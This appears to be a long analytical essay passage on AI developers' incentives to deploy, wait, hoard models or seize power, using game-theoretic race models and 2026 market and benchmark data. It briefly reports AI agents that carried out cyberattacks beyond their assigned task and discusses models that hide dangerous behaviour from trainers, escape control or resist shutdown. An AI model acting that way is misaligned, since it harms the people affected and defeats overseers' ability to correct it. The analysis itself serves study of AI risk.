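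The same logic can give shareholders a reason to fear a good outcome. If superintelligence made everything free, they would be as well off as everyone else but would have gained nothing from their shares. They would therefore worry that a company able to choose between enriching them and enriching everybody would choose everybody. Miller suggests that the company might reassure them by deliberately making its software incompatible with methods for building a benevolent AI. If the AI then accidentally improved beyond the company's control, it would be more likely to cause a disaster.

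In the MIRI interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Luke Muehlhauser objected that investors could refuse to fund something that might destroy everything. Miller compared an AGI company to a mine that probably holds a precious metal but may also hold a monster that would destroy civilisation. If one investor refuses, another will pay for the digging, or someone else will open the mine later. Since refusing doesn't make anyone safer, each investor may as well own a share of the metal. A self-interested investor cares about how much their own money changes the risk, and for most people that is practically nothing.

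This argument works only for small investors. The economist Robin Hanson, whose comment appears with Miller's chapter, noted that 83.2% of private US companies have a manager who is also the controlling shareholder. Such a person affects what happens, and would presumably consider outcomes in which money is worthless. Hanson suggested that private companies might therefore be the better place for ambitious AI research. That safeguard may weaken as developers list their shares, as Anthropic has, although a listing doesn't by itself give small shareholders control.

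Hanson's larger objection was that Miller's assumptions are extreme. He expects many companies to each improve a small part of the technology, so no single company would suddenly remake the world. Miller conceded that an explosion in AI's abilities would be a sharp break with every earlier technology, but still thought it had a significant chance of happening.

Miller's analysis only partly applies to seizing power. If a company's leaders took over the world and abolished existing property, the shares and the bond would both be worthless, so investors have no financial reason to object to a successful takeover. A failed attempt would give them one, because it would ruin the company while bondholders kept their money. Shareholders who cared only about money would tolerate a bid for power by a company that was failing anyway, but would object if leaders gave up a profitable business to attempt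 one.

### From ability to incentive

A developer might not gain by trying to seize power, even if superintelligence could overpower every institution. The developer would need a lead large enough to defeat everyone else at once. Its AI would have to obey the developer throughout the attempt, which may be harder to arrange than the takeover itself. Enough insiders would have to agree, and the company would have to be ready before any government stepped in.

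A company's need for insiders' cooperation probably restrains it most while it employs thousands of people. Engineers can resign or tell the police, and most didn't join to overthrow a government. But this protection shrinks as AI takes over their work. Cotra also worries that a chief executive could train a model to serve him without the other insiders knowing, so he wouldn't need their agreement.

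A company might also find allies inside the state. In the reading group, Joshua Fox gave the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a few hundred men with better technology defeating millions. Others answered that the Spanish had help from many local rebels and from diseases they brought by accident. With those corrections, the example suggests that a developer too weak to defeat a government might still help one faction in it defeat another.

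If the four conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four would hold would be only 24%. They aren't independent, since a larger lead would make a government easier to outmanoeuvre. Even so, the chance of success could be low when each condition looks likely on its own.

### What a rich company has to lose

A developer with a superintelligent model could probably earn enormous profits within the law. If its owners tried to seize power, they would risk those profits, and possibly their freedom or their lives, to control people who were already paying them.

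Suppose that the lawful business is worth 100 to its owners and a failed attempt to seize power is worth nothing. Ruling the world is worth only 150 to them, because ten times the money wouldn't bring ten times the enjoyment. Seizing power is then worthwhile only if it is more than 67% likely to succeed. If success depended on four independent conditions, each would have to be about 90% likely. If a better model raised the value of the lawful business to 130, the attempt would need an 87% chance of success. Greater capability therefore gives the owners more to lose, even as it makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

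This reply depends on the company expecting to keep its profits. If its leaders think there is a 50% chance that the government will confiscate the business or that a rival will seize power first, the lawful option is worth 50 instead of 100. They would then gain by attempting a takeover at any chance of success above 33%. The possibility of confiscation, which Christiano raises, makes a takeover less likely to succeed, but it also makes waiting less attractive. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's defensive case, a developer that expects to die if it does nothing has little to lose.

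Some people value power more than this. For someone who thought ruling the world was worth 1,000, a 10% chance of success would be enough to justify trying, even if their lawful business were secure. The people most determined to lead an AI company may have unusual preferences, and investors would have little financial reason to screen out those who want power if they also make money.

A company that fears losing its lawful profits has a good reason not to build weapons or attack rivals. That fear gives it much less reason to avoid becoming indispensable to a government, since each contract along the way is legal and profitable. A company could therefore gain a great deal of power through Cotra's first route without ever deciding to seek it.

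## When danger to the developer itself argues for waiting

A developer can profit or gain power from a model only while it controls the model. A superintelligent system that escaped that control could ruin or kill the people who built it, along with everyone else, so even a completely selfish developer has a reason to wait until its system is safer. This reason is much weaker for a human-level system, because people can usually find and correct its mistakes.

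### Mistakes that people can correct

If a human-level model makes a mistake in a contract, a lawyer can spot it, and the developer can fix the model, stop selling it or compensate the client. Releasing the model may also help the developer find its faults, as supporters of gradual release argue.

A large fleet of human-level systems could do damage that is harder to reverse. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months more powerful agents could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Paying for that damage could bankrupt a developer, but its owners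 would survive, and people could still take the hijacked computers offline.

A developer might be unable to withdraw a faulty superintelligence, because a system better than anyone at hacking and strategy could stop people from switching it off. Finding the fault before deployment is also harder. A lawyer can check a contract written by a human-level AI, but perhaps nobody can check a plan that no human expert could have devised. Mathematical proofs are an exception, since they are much easier to check than to find.

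Tests can also mislead. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, worries that engineers who train a model not to behave dangerously may instead teach it to hide the behaviour until people can no longer stop it. He calls this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to predict how someone will treat you once they have power over you. He thinks making a system safe enough to sell could take much less effort than making it reliably safe. If so, developers could have a profitable product and still not know whether the next version would kill them.

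### Deploying now or later

Karnofsky calls the resulting choice the deployment problem. He compares developers to people racing through a minefield in which a single mine could kill them all. A developer that moves too fast may cause a disaster, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may deploy first.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A developer has a superintelligent system and can fully deploy it now or after a delay. Success is worth 1. The chance of catastrophe is 20% now and 5% after the delay. During the delay, a rival deploys first with probability r, at the same 20% risk. If the rival's system is safe, the developer gets 10% of the value.

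Deploying now is worth 0.80. Waiting is worth

(1 − r) × 0.95 + r × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.95 − 0.87r,

so the developer should wait only if r is below about 17%.

In this calculation, a catastrophe is no worse for the developer than winning nothing. A developer that wants to survive would also count its own ruin as a loss.

| Loss from the developer's own ruin | Deploying now | Waiting | Waiting is better if r is below |
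| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.87r | 17% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 − 1.02r | 29% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.70 − 1.62r | 56% |

The top row might suit a company run for the small shareholders in Miller's argument, who can ignore outcomes in which all money is worthless. The company's managers may still want to avoid those outcomes because they could die in them.

Suppose a mistake with a human-level system would make the developer lose only a tenth of the prize, because the developer could correct it. With the same probabilities, the developer should wait only if r is below about 2%. A developer that sensibly rushed out its human-level models could therefore be wrong to do the same with a superintelligence, even if the competition hadn't changed.

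The value of r depends on how long the delay lasts. If a rival has a 3% chance each month of deploying first, r reaches 17% after about six months, 29% after about 11 months and 56% after a little over two years. If the safety work takes a year, only the developer in the bottom row would wait for it.

That developer may also deploy when it expects a loss from deploying. If r is 70%, deploying is worth −0.20, but waiting is worth −0.43, because the rival will probably impose the 20% risk anyway.

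### More rivals and better information

In the illustration, the developer can only deploy or wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each developer choose how careful to be. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

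A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. With an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. In the deploy-or-wait illustration, the loser keeps 10%, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, so that the full range of capability matters twice as much as the full range of safety.

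| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting safety still improves its chances of winning.

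Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when everyone knows every team's capability. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it. A leader that didn't know how close the second team was would have no reason to cut its safety so precisely.

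Adding rivals can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the maximum capability is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

AI developers are probably closest to the column where everyone knows every team's capability, because public tests show roughly who is ahead. Keeping models secret would make it less clear who is ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build trust, and so harder for them to agree to slow down.

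### When the size of the disaster doesn't matter

It seems natural to expect that a bad enough disaster would frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI, by which he means a system well beyond human level. Deploying costs I. With probability π, the system is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

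leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though their expected payoff is negative.

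Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 8 and a disaster costs each player 100. The suicide region then covers prizes from 10 to 35. With a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, the region covers prizes from 10 to 260. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which both players would be better off if nobody deployed, but it doesn't prevent deployment anywhere in that range.

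The disaster cancels out because Tan compares deploying first only with letting the other player deploy first, leaving out the possibility that nobody deploys. This is the same as setting r to 100% in the deploy-or-wait illustration. Deploying then beats waiting by 0.72, however much the developer fears its own ruin. At any lower r, waiting might avoid the danger, so the developer would wait if the loss were large enough.

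Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one from the research organisation RAND, in which players choose whether to race at all, and restraint is stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. He also leaves the best time to deploy for future research. He argues convincingly that fear won't restrain a developer that is certain its rival is about to deploy, but he doesn't show that developers are in that position. He places the race between the United States and China inside the suicide region without estimating any of the quantities that would put it there.

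The assumption that the loser gets nothing also fits countries fighting for dominance better than companies, since a developer that comes second may still have customers. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets at least 42% of the prize. Tan therefore suggests that developers commit in advance to sharing very large profits. He also proposes that they post a bond before deploying and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his model, eliminating the region this way requires a penalty of twice D, and he acknowledges that nobody could post that much when D represents global ruin.

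### What a warning would change

Contrary to what some people expect, Tan thinks a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to make developers more careful unless it led to penalties or profit-sharing. The disaster might convince everyone that D is larger than they thought, but D has already cancelled out of the developer's decision.

However, a real accident would probably also teach developers that their systems are more likely to fail. In Tan's formula, if the chance that a system is safe falls from 80% to 40%, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile rises from 10 to 20. Some developers would then wait, if only because they were less likely to win anything. An accident could also lower r by frightening rivals or governments. At least one developer's leader has responded to a warning by asking for more caution. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two developments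 that hardened his position on slowing down.

A warning can instead push a developer to deploy if it trusts itself more than its rivals. Suppose the rival in the deploy-or-wait illustration would run a 40% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%. The developer that counts its ruin as a loss of 5 should now wait only if r is below 34%, down from 56%. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to keep the careless rival from going first. In Tan's example, a developer that thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

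Karnofsky warns that developers can easily talk themselves into this position. Tan thinks they already have, and cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as leaders who justify racing on the grounds that they are more careful than others. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, describes Anthropic's "race to the top" as setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, which doesn't require building superintelligence first. But Zvi adds that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race too.

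### Withholding a model without stopping its use

A cautious developer can withhold a model from customers, stop its own staff from using it, or stop training stronger models. Withholding the model prevents customers from misusing it and makes it harder for rivals to copy. But the model could still escape from the developer's own computers, especially if it runs research there with little supervision.

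Suppose the developer in the illustration delays release but uses the model heavily in the meantime, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the developer values its own ruin at zero, waiting is worth 90% of what it was before, and is better than deploying only if r is below about 7%. If the chance of losing control is 16%, waiting is worse than deploying even without rivals.

Musk has suggested a similar delay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) instead asks developers to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. A developer that withholds its best model and uses it to build the next one may reach a more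 dangerous model sooner than if it had used the same chips to serve customers.

Stopping all internal use would be the safest way to wait, but safety researchers learn a lot by studying the model. They could run it in isolation, with few permissions, while the company stopped using it to train its next model.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developers should do most of their waiting after they have a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it fully. He takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. People who also care about future generations may want to wait much longer, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

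From this perspective, never building superintelligence is dangerous too, because everyone alive will eventually die of something else. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would give them about 1,400. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%.

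A short delay may be better than either. Bostrom's basic timing model balances deaths during the delay against the fall in the risk of catastrophe. If that risk starts at 20%, his formula gives these results.

| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The longest delay is justified when safety work progresses moderately fast. Waiting isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if the work achieves little, and rapid progress makes a long delay unnecessary because the work is soon finished.

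Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months after the system exists, when researchers can examine the real system for the first time and use its abilities to help them. Fast progress might continue for about another year and then slow down. His advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it can be worth reaching the capability sooner to start this work, and the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

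He also considers safety tests that developers repeat as the system improves. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are worthwhile only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failure.

Bostrom's calculation is for humanity as a whole and doesn't include a rival developer, but it suggests that some developers have more reason to wait than the deploy-or-wait illustration implies. A founder who mainly wants a long and healthy life could also get it from a competitor's superintelligence, if the competitor shares the medicine. If a rival's success leaves the founder with 90% of the value instead of 10%, waiting is better as long as r is below about 65%, even if the founder counts no loss from ruin. A founder who cares mostly about winning has much less reason to wait.

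Bostrom is wary of turning any of this into policy, because a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military projects exempt from the rules. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden jump in capability afterwards. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or the police apparatus required to enforce it might outlive its purpose.

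He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it avoids many of these problems. The leader uses some of its lead for safety work, and the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A lead that short might cover the first burst of safety work on a new system, but not the year of fast progress he expects after it.

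### Agreeing to wait

Developers could wait longer if their rivals waited too. Suppose a developer has two American rivals, each with a 15% chance of deploying first during the delay, and one foreign rival with a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, r is about 35%, so a developer that counts its ruin as a loss of 1 should deploy. If the American rivals agree to wait and keep their word, r falls to 10% and the developer should wait.

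Amodei's September 2026 essay can be read as an attempt to lower r. The Indian Express describes three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.
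- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Outlook India reports that Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made his own proposal for common limits.

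A promise to wait may be hard to keep, because each developer still wants to be first when the wait ends. Suppose that two equal developers agree to a delay and are then equally likely to deploy first, at the lower 5% risk. Each can expect

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.095 ≈ 0.52

from keeping the agreement, but could get 0.80 by secretly deploying at once. If each counts its ruin as a loss of 1, keeping the agreement is worth 0.47 and breaking it 0.60. At a loss of 5, keeping it is worth 0.27 and breaking it −0.20. The agreement therefore enforces itself only if both developers fear ruin a good deal more than they want to win (the break-even loss is about 1.9).

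Otherwise, somebody has to check that both are complying. Outside evaluators might do this by reporting whether a developer is following its safety rules without telling rivals how capable its model is. This would partly avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found from such information. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while rivals are known to be far from deploying. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, since a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with profit-sharing.

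In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The essay proposes principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. If a law applied to every American developer, none would have to rely on the others' promises.

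It wouldn't bind developers abroad. If the foreign rival in the example had a 30% chance of deploying first instead of 10%, even a perfect agreement among the Americans would leave r too high for the developer that counts its ruin as a loss of 1. Amodei says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Such restrictions might slow Chinese developers, but they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

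## How far ahead one developer can get

How long a developer can wait to deploy a model depends on how far behind its rivals are, as do most of its other choices. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the developer has time to use the model for research, build a business on it or seek power with it before anyone else has a comparable model.

A long lead makes selling more profitable too, but a developer without one mostly just loses customers to a rival if it refuses to sell. People therefore tend to expect hoarding if they think one developer will pull far ahead, and continued sales if they think the race will stay close.

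### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs in late 2008 about how far ahead one AI developer could get (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought AI could dramatically speed up growth, but they disagreed about whether the gains would stay inside one project, which Hanson called the "real sticking point".

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve each other. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

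The closest real case Hanson knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s the team built computer tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding a few years later and never dominated anything. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

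Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. If systems improve mainly by accumulating content (knowledge and skills) and developers share standards, the whole industry may grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". A project could get that far ahead only by finding a long series of powerful insights into AI design. He calculated that even 20 insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. He also saw no sign of such a series in AI research.

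Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay where they were made because AI systems of different designs can't easily exchange what they learn. Two systems that see the same apple form different concepts of it, and their later thoughts are in effect written in different languages. A system can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system with different code. He thought that by the time AIs were able to trade improvements, they could do AI research themselves, and one of them would probably have pulled ahead already. He attributed Engelbart's failure to a weak feedback loop, in which better tools did too little to speed up the next round of improvement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his forecast of a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours.

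Yudkowsky added that people would be left out even if AI systems did share their improvements. Comparative advantage implies that nobody should be unemployed, but some people are, partly because employers have to train workers, check their work and trust them. For a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person, explaining a task might take more time than the person's help would save. If he is right, a superintelligent system may gain nothing from the expertise of its developer's customers, even in fields where they have a comparative advantage.

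### What has happened since

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could buy learned content off the shelf and plug it into a new AI. People can now download it for free in open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced so that anyone can run or modify the models. Distillation also works between models of different designs. Both developments support Hanson's position.

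He was less accurate about how developers would build such systems. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right design, but today's language models learn largely from raw text. He could reply that the text is human content, which he had said an AI would need to inherit. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. He doubted that anyone could build a system that did biology research like a person but couldn't learn many other jobs, and the leading models are general.

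Direct exchange between models is still less developed. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that developers had little reason to join language models because the models had all learned from nearly the same text. This would no longer hold if one developer's model made discoveries that the others lacked.

None of this settles the main dispute. Yudkowsky's prediction is about a time when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and developers have not reached that point. Hanson's account fits the years since 2008 well, but people did most of the research in those years.

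Hanson also listed conditions that narrow the gap between competitors or make them mind it less, such as owning shares in each other. This is now partly true of AI. Google sells its own models but is also a shareholder, supplier and reseller of Anthropic, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Google would collect some of the profit if Anthropic pulled ahead, but its stake would reassure Google much less if Anthropic used its lead to seize power.

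### From months to capability

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead, meaning that its rival will match today's best model in four months. Suppose too that some measure of capability, such as the length of task a model can finish unaided, doubles every T months. With a lead of L months, the leader's score is

2^(L/T)

times the rival's.

| Lead | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 2 months | Doubles every month |
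| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |

The same four-month lead therefore amounts to a factor of 2 at the slowest rate and 16 at the fastest.

The gap widens because the leader speeds up first. Suppose a developer's score doubles every four months until its model is good enough to accelerate its research, and doubles every month from then on. When the leader reaches that level, the rival is at half of it. Over the next four months the leader's score doubles four times and the rival's doubles once, so the rival reaches the level where its own research accelerates. The leader is now 16 times ahead. After that both scores double monthly, and the ratio stays at 16 unless progress speeds up again.

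This assumes the rival follows the same path four months later. It might catch up sooner by distilling the leader's model or copying its methods. It might also fall further behind if the leader's profits let it buy more chips.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A four-month lead therefore amounted to less than 3 points before then and about 5 afterwards. The lead in points grew only in proportion to the pace of progress because the index rises by a steady number of points instead of doubling.

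A score 16 times as high doesn't mean 16 times the profit, since many ordinary tasks gain nothing from a better model. The gap becomes very valuable if it lets the leader offer something customers want that the rival can't do at all, or if it cuts costs enough to be a drastic innovation. It is equally hard to infer a developer's power from a score. A small advantage in finding security flaws might let a developer break into a rival's computers, while a huge advantage in mathematics might not help it win any conflict.

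Faster progress also doesn't give the leader more time. In every column of the table's middle row, the rival matches the leader's current model in four months. The leader may have a better model by then, but anything it wants to finish while the current one is unmatched has to take less than four months.

### How long leads last

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the top position changed 17 times between then and July 2026. In that period, the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

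These times at the top are for individual models, and a company can replace its own top model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro followed o3 in Epoch AI's list of record-holders. Companies have therefore sometimes led for longer than seven weeks. But many of the margins are tiny. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro with a score of 161 to 160. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 156 to 167, so the one-point difference may not reflect a real lead.

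Developers further back are months behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

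The figures in months and points don't quite match. At 14 points a year, the index's pace since September 2024, a gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress. Part of the reason may be that the two figures measure different things, a distinction that *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) draws for another index. The lag in months is the time since a closed model first did as well, while the gap in points is the distance to the best closed model now. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored about 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, but three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.

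The real lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, making some models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which are harder to tune for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis the lag would be seven or eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a test of reasoning about furniture assembly also showed a lag of about seven months. Private tests may overstate the gap, though, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and poor hosting can lower the models' scores.

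### What a short lead earns

Customers pay well for a model only while it is new. TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. On Vercel's platform, open-weight models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

The price of any given level of AI ability falls very quickly. The investment research company Morningstar calculated that processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026. That is a fall of 97%, or a halving roughly every four months. A developer that left a finished model idle for a year could expect to charge about a seventh of the original price for its use. Its profit might fall by less, because running costs have been falling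 too.

Competitors also cut the prices of models that are still near the top. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagships by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut that of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that differences between advanced models may narrow.

Falling behind can slow a developer's revenue growth within a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 45% in the third. Zvi thinks this was largely because several Claude models disappointed customers while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, although a seasonal dip may have contributed.

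This gives a developer that is a few months ahead a strong reason to sell its best model promptly, unless it has a very good internal use for the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly concludes that a fixed level of capability is unlikely to give a company a lasting advantage, so the company must keep improving its models or offer better services around them.

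### Models missing from the rankings

All these measurements leave out models that only their developers can test. For example, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician system as unreleased and gives no score for it.

Suppose developer A uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, and developer B does so for two. If they release equally good models on the same day, they tie in the rankings. But A has had its model for six months and B for only two, so A is four months ahead. If capability doubles every month, A's best internal model is 16 times as capable as B's.

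Public rankings can also overstate a lead. If the developer that trails in public has been holding its models back for longer than its rival, the rival's actual lead is smaller or doesn't exist. If all developers delay release by the same amount, the lead in months is correct, but the rankings understate how capable the best models are.

The lag between released models probably understates how far open-weight models are behind the best internal model. Kokotajlo guesses that the public usually waits three to nine months to hear of a new capability. If closed developers wait that long to release a model, and open-weight developers publish as soon as training ends, a four-month lag between released models means the best open model is seven to 13 months behind the best internal one.

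The rankings will become less reliable if the argument that developers will hoard their models is right. A developer that pulled far ahead but kept its models for its own research would appear to be making no progress, and its rivals might seem to be catching up.

### Could every developer refuse to sell?

Close competition normally encourages developers to sell access to their AI, but in theory it could discourage them. In an online discussion about AGI projects, one participant imagined several equally advanced developers deciding whether to sell access. Each would first have to spend $10 million on a website, customer support and monitoring for misuse. A sole seller would make $100 million. If several sold, competition would push the price down to the running cost, and each would lose its $10 million.

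With two developers, one of them faces these payoffs:

| | The other declines | The other sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell | $90 million | −$10 million |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

Both would rather nobody sold than both sold. The participant thought they might all realise this and hold back without an explicit agreement.

However, mutual refusal isn't stable, because either developer can gain $90 million by starting to sell. In the stable outcomes, exactly one developer sells, but the example doesn't determine which. If both choose at random, with odds that make selling and declining equally attractive, each sells with a probability of 90%, and the chance that nobody sells is 1%. With five developers, each sells with a probability of about 44%, and the chance that nobody sells is about 6%. That chance stays below 10% however many developers there are.

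Rivals could deter a developer from selling first by threatening to sell too. But if the $100 million is a year's income, the first seller recovers its $10 million in about five weeks, so the threat works only if rivals can respond within that time. Each rival would also lose $10 million by responding, which makes the threat hard to believe.

A need for revenue makes refusing to sell even less stable, because an unspoken agreement not to sell would end when the developer with the least money started selling. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi. With $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, it might survive more than a year without sales, but probably not two. Google and Meta could last much longer because they have advertising income.

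The example also assumes that competing sellers earn nothing, which hasn't been true. In the first half of 2026, when several developers were selling similar models, Anthropic earned far more from customers than it spent on serving them. After other operating costs, it lost $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the example, if each of several sellers earned $30 million before the initial cost, each would be $20 million better off selling than not selling, whatever the others did.

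The participant who proposed the example doubted it would happen. A basic service might cost much less than $10 million to set up. The first seller would probably keep an advantage, as ChatGPT did even after Claude became as good or better. And a market rarely goes unserved when one company could profit from it.

Every developer might still withhold its model if each had a better use for it. Suppose selling would cost a developer $95 million in lost research and help to rivals. Even a sole seller would then end up $5 million worse off, so each developer would decline to sell whatever the others did. If several close competitors stopped selling their best models at once, it would be more plausible that each had a better use for its model than that they had an unspoken agreement.

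A developer far ahead of the rest can more easily keep its strongest models to itself and sell weaker ones. When developers are close, any of them can win customers by releasing a slightly better model than the others sell. Each has a reason to keep releasing better models until the harm from helping rivals and doing less research would outweigh the revenue from the next release.

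## What developers did with their strongest models in 2026

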